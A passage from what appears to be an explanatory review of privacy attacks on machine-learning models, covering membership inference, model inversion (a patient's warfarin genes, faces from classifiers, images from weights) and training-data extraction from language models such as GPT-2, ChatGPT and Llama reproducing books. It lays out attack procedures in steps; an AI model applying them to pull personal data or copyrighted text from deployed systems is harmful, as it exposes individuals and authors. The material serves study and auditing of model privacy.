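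Even LiRA's most confident calls were often wrong. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents with the highest scores for the 140-million-weight model, from a pool in which half were members, and found that only 713 were members. LiRA does detect some signal that tests using less computation miss, but it still makes many mistakes and needs far more computing power than most people testing a model have. These models are small by current standards, and the results for larger ones could differ.

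### A coin flip for every document

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used a real model with a fully published training recipe. OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 1 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a final "mid-training" stage, and they released the data, its order and the intermediate models. Banaei and colleagues repeated the final stage with a few changes:

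1. They collected documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They formed 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and how improbable the text was under the model before the stage began.
2. They flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.
3. They ran the stage in the original data order, replacing about 0.2% of the text chunks with the inserted documents.
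4. They compared the result with the institute's own released model, which had processed the same text in the same order everywhere else.

That released model is the exact counterfactual, which outsiders normally don't have. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents inserted at most once. Banaei and colleagues had searched all the earlier training data for these documents and discarded any with a verbatim overlap of 40 words or more.

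Let L(d) be the average log-probability per token of document d. Its gain is

τ(d) = L_treated(d) − L_control(d)

and the effect of inclusion is the average difference in gain between the inserted document and its held-out partner. That came to 0.0221, which means that one exposure made each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure clearly leaves a trace.

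The trace is much less useful for judging one document without its partner. Using the gain as the score gave an AUC of 0.767 and detected 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Documents vary too much, with the difference within pairs having a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the effect itself. ArXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted still gained 0.0421 per token, presumably because the model had trained on thousands of other arXiv papers, while insertion itself added only 0.0232.

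Setting a separate cutoff for each source reduced the problem and raised the share of members caught to 16.5%. Most of the improvement came from StackExchange posts, where the test caught 52.0% of members, compared with only 5.5% for arXiv papers. Dividing each score by an estimate of its own noise raised the overall share to 31.4%. Both refinements require non-members from the right source and a nearly perfect reference.

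The next table shows that the reference matters a great deal. Its last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect that a collection was in the training data.

| Reference | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven tests) | 0.566 | 1.6% | not reported |
| The model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| The same stage with the data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
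| The exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

An outsider who could retrain the model on the same data would do almost as well as one with the counterfactual, but the main difficulty is reconstructing that data.

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers several times. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough because there were about 100 pairs at each level, but text that appears on many websites is evidently much easier to detect.

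Later training weakens a document's effect on the model. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the training stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Those inserted late kept more of their effect, but it was smaller to begin with because the size of each weight adjustment shrinks towards zero during the stage. These differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable at the end.

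Developers then turn such a model into an assistant by training it on example answers, preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable results. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official version of this process, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell to 0.697, but the test caught 4.7% of training documents at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than before. The documents that stood out were often different from those that had stood out before this training.

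### One document or a whole collection

Suppose someone tests 10,000 documents, of which 5,000 are members. A test that catches 3.8% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members will flag 190 members and 50 non-members, so a positive call is right 79% of the time. If only 100 of the 10,000 are members, it will flag about 4 members and 99 non-members, and a positive call is right about 4% of the time. In general,

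precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of candidates that are members, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. Someone asking about a single document usually has no good estimate of π, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. Even for papers inserted eight times, which the test catches 79% of the time, a positive call is right only about 44% of the time if one candidate in a hundred is a member.

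A collection is easier to detect because the variation between documents averages out. The average difference within pairs, divided by its standard deviation, is 0.0221/0.0309, or about 0.71. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard formula gives the number of pairs as

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

which rounds up to 13. The two numbers in the bracket are the normal-distribution values for 5% and 80%. Banaei and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data, and the test detected the effect in 81% of draws.

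The calculation holds only when the non-members are the same kind of text as the documents being tested. When 13 arXiv papers that had never been in the training data were compared with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly declared the papers members more than 99.9% of the time. Adding papers doesn't help, because the spillover affects all of them. A publisher using such a test as evidence would need articles of the same kind that were unpublished or otherwise excluded from the training data, as well as a close reference model.

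### Why fine-tuned models are easier

Companies often continue training a pretrained model on a smaller collection, such as their own documents. This fine-tuning usually involves thousands of texts instead of billions, and several epochs instead of one. The questioner can also use the public model that the company started from as a reference, without having to train one. It is a good reference because it differs from the target only by the training on the private documents. For OLMo, the model from before the final stage was a poor reference because 50 billion tokens of mostly unrelated text separated it from the target.

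Fine-tuned models still learn the subject as well as the individual texts, which makes members harder to identify. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Pythia model for three epochs on 10,000 educational texts. The loss per token fell by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on unseen texts from the same source, so most of the improvement did not depend on membership. The largest drops occurred on specialist vocabulary that both groups shared. Their test slides short windows along the text and counts those in which the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the original, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the result. Over eleven datasets, it averaged an AUC of 0.839 and caught 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier test.

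*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. A training step raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it has little effect on tokens the model already predicts confidently. The membership score is the total rise in log-probability at the wrongly guessed tokens divided by the total fall. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the test identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the previous best test.

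The fine-tuning method matters as much as the test. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, which takes fewer computing resources than updating every weight. When Ilić and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning for GPT-2 on news articles, the share of members detected fell from 82.6% to 1.5%. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, it fell from 99.0% to 17.6%. They consider pretrained models an open challenge because the membership signal in those models is far weaker and more diffuse.

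The same group then replaced the hand-designed score with a learned one. Anyone who fine-tunes a public model knows which texts they used, so labelled examples are easy to produce. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained a classifier on three text collections and ten transformers, the design behind most current language models. The classifier's AUC was 0.908 on transformers it had not seen and between 0.936 and 0.972 on three models with other designs. It depended most on features that compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning.

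These experiments used members and non-members from the same datasets, so differences in date don't explain the results. But half of the texts were members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, and a test catches 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, about 40% of the texts it flags will be members. For the GPT-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA, the figure would be about 1.5%, hardly better than the 1% expected from picking texts at random.

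## What is recovered when a classifier is run backwards?

A membership test starts with a complete record, while model inversion starts with less, and what it can recover depends on what the questioner has. Someone with most of a patient's record can try to infer the missing fact, which is called attribute inference. Someone with only the name of a class can search for an image that the classifier would put in that class, which is called class-image reconstruction. Someone with the weights can try to solve for the training examples themselves.

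### A patient's gene from a drug dose

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers have therefore built models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other medicines. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked whether someone who knew a patient's dose could use such a model to work out the genes. Their method only needs to run the model forwards:

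1. List every way of completing the patient's record, with each possible variant of the gene and each possible value of anything else unknown.
2. Run the model on each completed record to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each completion by how common its values are and by how well the predicted dose fits the real one.
4. Add up the weights for each variant and guess the variant with the largest total.

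As a formula, the total for variant t is

score(t) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) · Π p_i(x′_i)

where the sum covers the completed records x′ that contain t. Here y is the real dose, f(x′) the predicted one, π the probability of the real dose given that prediction, and p_i the frequency of each value in the population.

Suppose a patient takes 26 mg a week, the gene is the only unknown, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

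| VKORC1 variants | Frequency | Predicted dose | Fit to 26 mg (1 = perfect) | Frequency × fit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.34 | 42 mg | 0.135 | 0.046 | 8% |
| A/G | 0.36 | 33 mg | 0.682 | 0.246 | 42% |
| A/A | 0.30 | 24 mg | 0.969 | 0.291 | 50% |

Without the model, the best guess would be A/G. With it, the best guess is A/A, at even odds.

Fredrikson and colleagues trained their dose model on 2,644 patients. The attack identified the VKORC1 combination correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common combination. A model trained directly to predict the gene was about 5 points more accurate than the attack. On CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model was more accurate than always guessing the most common combination, which is right 75% of the time.

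Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objects that an inference like this works just as well on people who were never in the data. The warfarin results mostly support him. The attack was only 3 or 4 points more accurate on training patients than on others, so at least 18 of its 22 points of improvement would remain if the patient had refused to take part.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested the objection more widely. Imputation means filling in a missing value from knowledge of the population. Earlier attacks revealed no more than imputation did. For a person's race in census data, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and the best attack 83%. That attack used the same population knowledge as imputation, and two attacks that used only the model's outputs were right 6%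 of the time.

The model mattered more when the attacker knew little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans also built an attack that reads the weights and looks for the neurons most correlated with the sensitive value. They used it to pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic, and varied how many similar records the attacker already had. This is the share of the 100 who really were:

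| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack using the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the weights | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When the attacker has only 50 records, access to the weights doubles the attacker's success rate, because the model has learned population patterns that the attacker couldn't have learned from so few records. With 5,000 records, the model adds little. Jayaraman and Evans found that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training set, and that differentially private training did not reduce it, since that only limits the influence of any one record. McSherry's argument is therefore a good answer to a patient wondering whether to join a study, but a weaker one for a hospital deciding whether to publish a model, because publication can expose patients who never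 joined.

The objection also fails for models that memorize. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree came from a survey of how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. Using the published counts of how many respondents had followed each branch, the attack identified about 12 of the 332 respondents as cheaters. These were 21% of those who had admitted to cheating, and there were no false accusations. When the researchers grew new trees on half the respondents, the attack was far more precise for people in that half than for the others. A tree grown on 332 people can have branches that describe only a few of them, whereas a dose formula fitted to 2,644 patients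 can't single out small groups in this way.

### A face from a name

Trying every possible value works for a gene with three variants but not for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. For face recognition, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, but changed the image and left the weights alone. They started from a blank image, calculated how each pixel affected the network's probability for a named person, adjusted all the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeated. The general form of the search is

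x* = argmin over x of [ L(f(x), y) + α R(x) ]

where L is the loss for the chosen person y, R is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and α sets its strength. R is the prior: whatever the questioner assumes about images before looking at the classifier.

The networks had learned to recognize 40 people from seven photographs each. Crowd workers tried to pick the person in the recovered image out of a line-up. They succeeded more than 80% of the time for the simplest network and less often for the two networks with hidden layers, though still much more often than chance.

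Using faces helped because each class was one person, so an average of the class still looks like that person. A "wren" class holds birds in many poses and settings, and their average is a brown blur. Shokri and colleagues raised this objection to class averages. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of search on networks that separated animals from vehicles and got blurry, noisy images that matched no training photograph.

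### What the prior brings with it

Later attacks mainly improved the prior. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, compared ten reconstruction methods, including these:

- MI-Face, the 2015 search, which they ran with no prior.
- DeepDream, originally a way to study what networks have learned, which penalizes jagged and extreme pixel values.
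- DeepInversion, which also requires the image to produce internal statistics like those the target stored during training.
- Revealer, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), which searches inside a generator.

A generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. It learns to do so from an outside image collection, by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Revealer adjusts z and leaves the pixels to the generator G:

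z* = argmin over z of L(f(G(z)), y)

Every candidate now looks like a plausible face, because the generator produces little else. The classifier's scores only determine which candidate is selected. If the outside photographs show other people, the result's resemblance to the right person must have come from the classifier. Skin texture, lighting and teeth may have come entirely from the generator, so a sharp image is not evidence that the classifier stored one.

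Wen and colleagues ran the attacks on networks trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 celebrity photographs. The networks' average memorization, by Feldman's definition, fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as the training set grew. FID measures the distance between two collections of images, and lower is better. SSIM measures how similar each result is to its nearest training photograph, with 1 for identical images. Coverage is the share of training photographs that are the nearest match to at least one result.

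| Attack | FID, 1,000 photos | FID, 20,000 photos | SSIM, 1,000 photos | SSIM, 20,000 photos | Coverage, 20,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-Face | 362 | 337 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 55% |
| DeepDream | 337 | 370 | 0.079 | 0.346 | 7% |
| DeepInversion | 287 | 235 | 0.100 | 0.153 | 22% |
| Revealer | 117 | 93 | 0.101 | 0.162 | 38% |

Revealer's images are by far the most realistic, but they did not get worse as memorization fell by two-thirds. They probably would have if the attack were extracting stored photographs from the network. Their SSIM rose, though some of that rise is probably chance, since a larger training set offers more near matches. Wen and colleagues suspect that current attacks mostly capture general information about the training set, and none of the ten attacks reconstructed a training set exactly.

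The scores are also easy to misread. MI-Face has the highest coverage in the table because its images are close to noise, so their nearest matches scatter widely. DeepDream has the best SSIM and the worst FID. Researchers often test a reconstruction by checking whether another classifier assigns it to the intended class, but Wen and colleagues produced images resembling random noise for which such a classifier did so with over 90% confidence. They propose reporting closeness and coverage together, and requiring an attack to output exactly as many images as the training set holds, chosen without looking at that set.

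Prior knowledge causes a similar problem in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a test for military image classifiers. The test averages four scores, one of which measures whether a model that describes images in words can identify the classes. Most of the experiments used STL-10, whose labelled pictures come from ImageNet, and many of these also used an image generator trained on ImageNet. The generator may therefore have been trained on pictures from the same source as the classifier's. The scores could still help an army judge whether a captured classifier would reveal which vehicles it recognizes. To find out whether it reveals its training photographs, one could repeat the attack on a classifier trained on different photographs of the same vehicles and check whether the results were less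 like the original classifier's training photographs.

### Training examples from the weights

Haim and colleagues didn't search for an image that the classifier favours. They looked for a set of images that would explain the weights. Their method relies on an earlier theorem about classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. After such a network gets every training example right, further training can still lower the loss, and the weights keep changing. For certain simple networks, the theorem shows that the direction of the weights settles into a state where

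θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0

θ is the list of all the weights, Φ is the network's output, and x_i is a training example with label y_i. The gradient ∇Φ(θ; x_i) lists how much the output on that example would change if each weight changed slightly. The weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients at the training points, as expected, since training built them up by adding such gradients step by step. The multiplier λ_i is zero except for examples on the margin, which the network classifies least confidently, so at best the method can recover only those.

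The attacker knows θ and has to find the rest:

1. Create at least twice as many random images as the training set is thought to contain, and label half of them +1 and half −1.
2. Give each image a multiplier λ.
3. Adjust the images and multipliers to shrink the gap between θ and the weighted sum, with penalties for negative multipliers and impossible pixel values.

Haim and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images, either handwritten digits (odd or even) or CIFAR-10 pictures (animals or vehicles). They recovered dozens of the training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognizable. It was the first time anyone had recovered a substantial number of training images from a classifier's weights. However, the networks were unusual in that they were trained for a million passes over the data, starting from very small weights in the first layer, and the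 CIFAR network classified only 77.6% of new images correctly.

Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with 1,000 images each, which gave 100,000 candidates per network, many of them noise. They found the best candidates by comparing them with the real training set. An attacker can't do that, and the rules that Wen and colleagues propose forbid it.

### One set of weights, many training sets

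The equation can hold for training sets that never existed. Take a linear classifier with two weights, w = (1, 0), which multiplies each pixel of a two-pixel image by its weight and adds the results. Its gradient is simply the image, so with one example of each class the equation becomes

w = λ₁x₁ − λ₂x₂

Suppose the real examples were (1, 0), labelled +1, and (−1, 0), labelled −1. With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is ½(1, 0) − ½(−1, 0) = (1, 0), as required. But with the same labels and multipliers, the examples (1, b) and (−1, b) also give (1, 0) for any b, because the second coordinates cancel. There are two equations, one for each weight, and six unknowns: four pixel values and two multipliers.

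A larger network gives more equations. Many networks use neurons that output zero for some images and respond to others. With one hidden layer, the equation for a neuron's weights adds up only the images that the neuron responds to, so a thousand neurons can give a thousand different sums over the same images. The CIFAR network had about 4.07 million weights, and its 500 training images contained about 1.54 million pixel values. Haim and colleagues offer this surplus of equations over unknowns as an intuitive reason why the attack works. With 5,000 images, the same network would have far fewer equations than unknowns, because there would be about 15 million pixel values to find. Haim and colleagues did find that reconstruction became harder as the training set grew.

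Counting equations can still overstate how much they reveal. If two images have the same label and activate exactly the same neurons, the weights depend only on their combined total. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove that the equation still holds if such a pair is merged into a single average image, or if one image is split into two by moving it in opposite directions. They also show that, for networks with one hidden layer whose training examples never vary in some direction, like the second pixel above, training sets arbitrarily far from the real one can satisfy the attack's conditions perfectly.

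That proof leaves open whether the search would find the real set anyway, so they tested it. They trained a network on 500 artificial points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search from points at various distances. Every run satisfied the equation about equally well, with final errors between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting points moved further from the true distance. They then trained networks on CIFAR images after adding a constant to every pixel. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed. The failed reconstructions looked like averages of several images, as the merging result predicts.

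The only prior in these experiments was the range of possible pixel values, which Haim and colleagues had used both to start and to constrain their search. An attacker usually knows this range for photographs, so the result gives little reason to think that an ordinary image classifier is safe to publish. A secret shift could help, but Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to infer it from the model. They also conclude that networks trained for longer are less vulnerable, whereas Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions after longer training. Both results can be right, because longer training makes the equation more exact, which helps a search that starts in the right place, but also allows false solutions to lie further away.

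So far, the method has mostly been limited to small networks. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended it to classifiers with more than two classes, on images of up to 32 × 32 pixels. When Wen and colleagues applied the original version to a standard image network trained on 1,000 celebrity faces, the reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.039, far below the 0.4 above which Haim and colleagues counted a reconstruction as good. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), all attacks of this family are limited to training sets of at most a few thousand examples, and mostly to simple networks.

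*ImpMIA* uses the same equation for membership inference. The questioner supplies a pool of real candidate records and looks for those that best account for the weights. This pool is a much stronger prior than a range of pixel values, because the questioner only has to choose among existing records rather than invent images.

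## How much of its training text will a language model give back?

To reconstruct a classifier's training photographs, the questioner has to supply a generator, a range of pixel values or a pool of candidates. A language model produces its own candidates, because some of the text it outputs is copied from its training data. The hard part is identifying the copied text, so training-data extraction involves generating a lot of text, ranking it with a membership test and keeping the highest-ranked samples.

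Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tried this on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. Its loss on training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, and the usual view was that such a model would not leak. They went about it like this:

1. Generate 200,000 samples of 256 tokens in each of three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness at the start, and from snippets of five to ten tokens taken from other web pages.
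2. Rank each set by six different scores.
3. For each of the 18 combinations, pick 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked samples, search the web for them, and ask OpenAI to compare them with the training data.

Of the 1,800 samples, 604 contained memorized text. This is how many of each 100 did, for three of the six scores:

| Ranking score | Empty prompt | Extra randomness | Web snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
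| Likelihood alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Likelihood compared with a smaller GPT-2's | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Likelihood compared with zlib-compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Likelihood alone mostly favoured text that is easy for any model to predict, such as one phrase repeated over and over. The zlib score is the compression test that did barely better than guessing on Pythia's training data, where it was applied to randomly chosen training passages. Here it only needed to pick out the most extreme cases among 200,000 samples, so it could work even if nearly all of the training data left no detectable trace.

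Most of the 604 samples were public material such as news headlines, software licences and error logs, but 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the memorized text appeared on only one web page, although a page can repeat the same string many times.

### Checking by machine

The 604 samples amount to about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They suspected that models were copying far more and that checking by hand was missing it. So they generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models with public training data and looked up the output in a sorted index of that data. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. This was double the 25-token limit they had found for accidental overlap in news articles written after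 the datasets were compiled, to be safe.

Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the generated tokens belonged to passages copied from the training data, which yielded between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings per model. A billion tokens was too small a sample to rank the models. Pythia 1.4B gave 811,000 strings and the larger GPT-Neo 6B gave 591,000, but as the models generated more text, Pythia began to repeat itself sooner and GPT-Neo overtook it. After generating 500 times as much text, GPT-Neo had produced over 30 million strings.

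Other researchers had measured memorization by giving a model the true opening of a training passage and checking whether it completed the rest word for word. They typically found that models could do this for about 1% of their training data. An outsider doesn't have the true openings, so this was supposed to be an upper limit on what an attack could extract. Nasr and colleagues compared this method with undirected generation on GPT-Neo 6B. Of the 5,010 passages that the model completed from their openings, undirected generation produced 1,799, or 36%. It also produced 618 passages that the model had failed to complete, which showed that the first method did not give a true upper limit.

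Companies train chatbots to converse instead of continuing a text, which hides memorization but does not remove it. Nasr and colleagues recovered over 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports obtaining near-verbatim blocks of a Harry Potter book, up to 9,070 words long, from commercial models.

### Measuring without generating

The completion test misses passages because it usually relies on greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from Pythia 12B's training data in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 correctly. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding took a different one and diverged from the passage.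 With random sampling, as in most products, the model would have output the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time.

They propose measuring that chance directly. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

p_z = p(token 1 | opening) × p(token 2 | opening, token 1) × …

Nobody has to generate any text. The questioner feeds in the real passage once, reads off the probability the model gives to each actual token, and multiplies. This requires access to probabilities for text of the questioner's choosing, which in practice usually means having the weights. The number of tries n needed to see the passage at least once with probability p is then

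n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For a 50-token continuation, small differences per token add up quickly:

| Typical probability per token | Chance of all 50 | Tries needed on average | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 3 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 | 446 |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,302 |
| 0.50 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Ordinary text falls far below the top of this table. The model had about a one in two million chance of generating the six-word sentence about a wren in a teapot, and would have about a one in 10⁵² chance of generating 50 tokens with the same average loss.

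Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched. The extraction rate depends a good deal on the measure used. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives a rate of 7.2% with greedy decoding and 20.9% using the model's probabilities. Both figures count only exact copies, so they exclude a continuation with even one changed comma.

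### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. The researchers chose half of the books at random and the other half by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

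The study took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. It counted a continuation as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 0.87 per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

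To test whether the 0.1% cutoff was too lenient, they ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one novel of about 62,000 overlapping passages, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability below one in 10¹⁵ to every continuation except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The cutoff could probably be much lower, so the coverage figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

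Most models had memorized little of most books. Coverage was usually below 2%, even for the largest Llama models, but it was much higher in the exceptions. The next table shows the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the plaintiffs, at three stricter cutoffs. The developers of all three models had trained them on Books3.

| Model | Book | Chance ≥ 1% | Chance ≥ 10% | Chance ≥ 50% |
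|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the original 0.1% cutoff, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was 96.3%. It had also memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1%, compared with 3.9% and 5.8% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Popular books were memorized most, probably because so many websites quote them. But popularity can't explain why models of the same size differ so much on the same book. Cooper and colleagues attribute those differences to training choices, such as whether developers remove duplicate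 text.

An average over the whole collection doesn't show how memorization varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. If the books were equally long, a model that had memorized 0.6% of every book would have the same average as one that had memorized 1,200 whole books and nothing else. The first model could output only a few scattered paragraphs from any author, while the second could replace the books it had memorized. Averages are the right measure for comparing two training recipes, but an author wants to know about one book, and a random sample of passages will almost certainly contain nothing from it.

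The coverage test supplies a fresh piece of real text for every continuation, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that a model will output a book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 70B would do so with *Harry Potter*. They supplied only the first few words and then repeatedly fed the model's own output back in, adding the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992, where 1 is identical. The decoding method had no randomness, so repeating the experiment should give the same text. They regard this as an extreme case, and most of the other books they tested would not be reproduced this way.

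Coverage also depends on the length of the opening. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with a 50-token opening and nearly 80% with an 800-token one. Longer openings made no difference on the 2025 novel, so a longer opening does not by itself make a text extractable.

### What extraction says about membership

If a model has a reasonable chance of continuing a passage verbatim for 50 tokens, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data, but weaker evidence of where the passage came from. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It still reproduced several passages that appear in a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including quotations from the King James Bible, Malcolm X and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The model must have learned them from other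 sources. To show that a developer used a particular book, one would need to extract text that appears only in that book.

A passage that can't be extracted may still have been in the training data. Llama's developers used all of Books3, but most of its passages can't be extracted from any Llama model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues also found no correlation between how exposed a passage was to LiRA and how easy it was to extract. They took the members among the 1,000 documents that LiRA scored highest and calculated the chance that their 140-million-weight model would continue each one correctly from its first 50 tokens. For the easiest member, the chance was about one in 100,000, so someone would need about 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing the correct continuation.

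For example, suppose models trained without a passage assign its tokens a typical probability of 0.10, and models trained with it assign them 0.12. Over 50 tokens, training has made the passage about 9,000 times more probable, which LiRA may well detect, but the chance that the model generates it is still about one in 10⁴⁶. By contrast, any large model can recite a common software licence, but removing one copy from the training data would change nothing that LiRA could measure. LiRA depends on how much one document changed the probability, and extraction depends on how high the probability ended up. The experiment covers only a small model trained for one epoch, though, and the two risks may overlap more in larger models with more memorized text.

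Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that neither memorization risk nor extraction risk limits the other. They measure memorization much as Feldman does, by the difference that training on a record makes, and extraction by the chance that someone who doesn't know a secret can get it into a short list of guesses by querying the model.

A model can memorize a secret that nobody can reliably extract. Suppose the secret is four tokens long, and at each step the model divides its probability equally among the right token and three decoys. The right token's probability of 0.25 is far above chance, so a loss test will flag the secret. But there are 4⁴ = 256 equally probable sequences, so a list of 16 guesses contains the right one only one time in 16. When a 410-million-weight Pythia model was trained on data of this kind, a loss test separated the secrets from unseen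 text perfectly, and 16 guesses recovered one secret in 16.

In the opposite construction, the model outputs a secret in full after one unrelated prompt, but its predictions on the secret's own document are the same as if it had never been trained on the secret. A loss test examines only those predictions, so it misses the secret. Che and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning two models with about 1.5 billion weights. The special prompt recovered the secret at least 98% of the time. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of the common membership tests detected between 8% and 23% at a 5% false-positive rate. The common tests detected nearly all secrets of 16 tokens, and LiRA separated members from non-members perfectly at every length, so membership tests miss less in practice than in the proof.

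Both constructions require someone to choose the training data for the purpose, and Che and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces the decoy pattern. Still, the constructions show that an auditor can't infer from a clean result on one test that the other would also be clean.

### How much do membership scores help?

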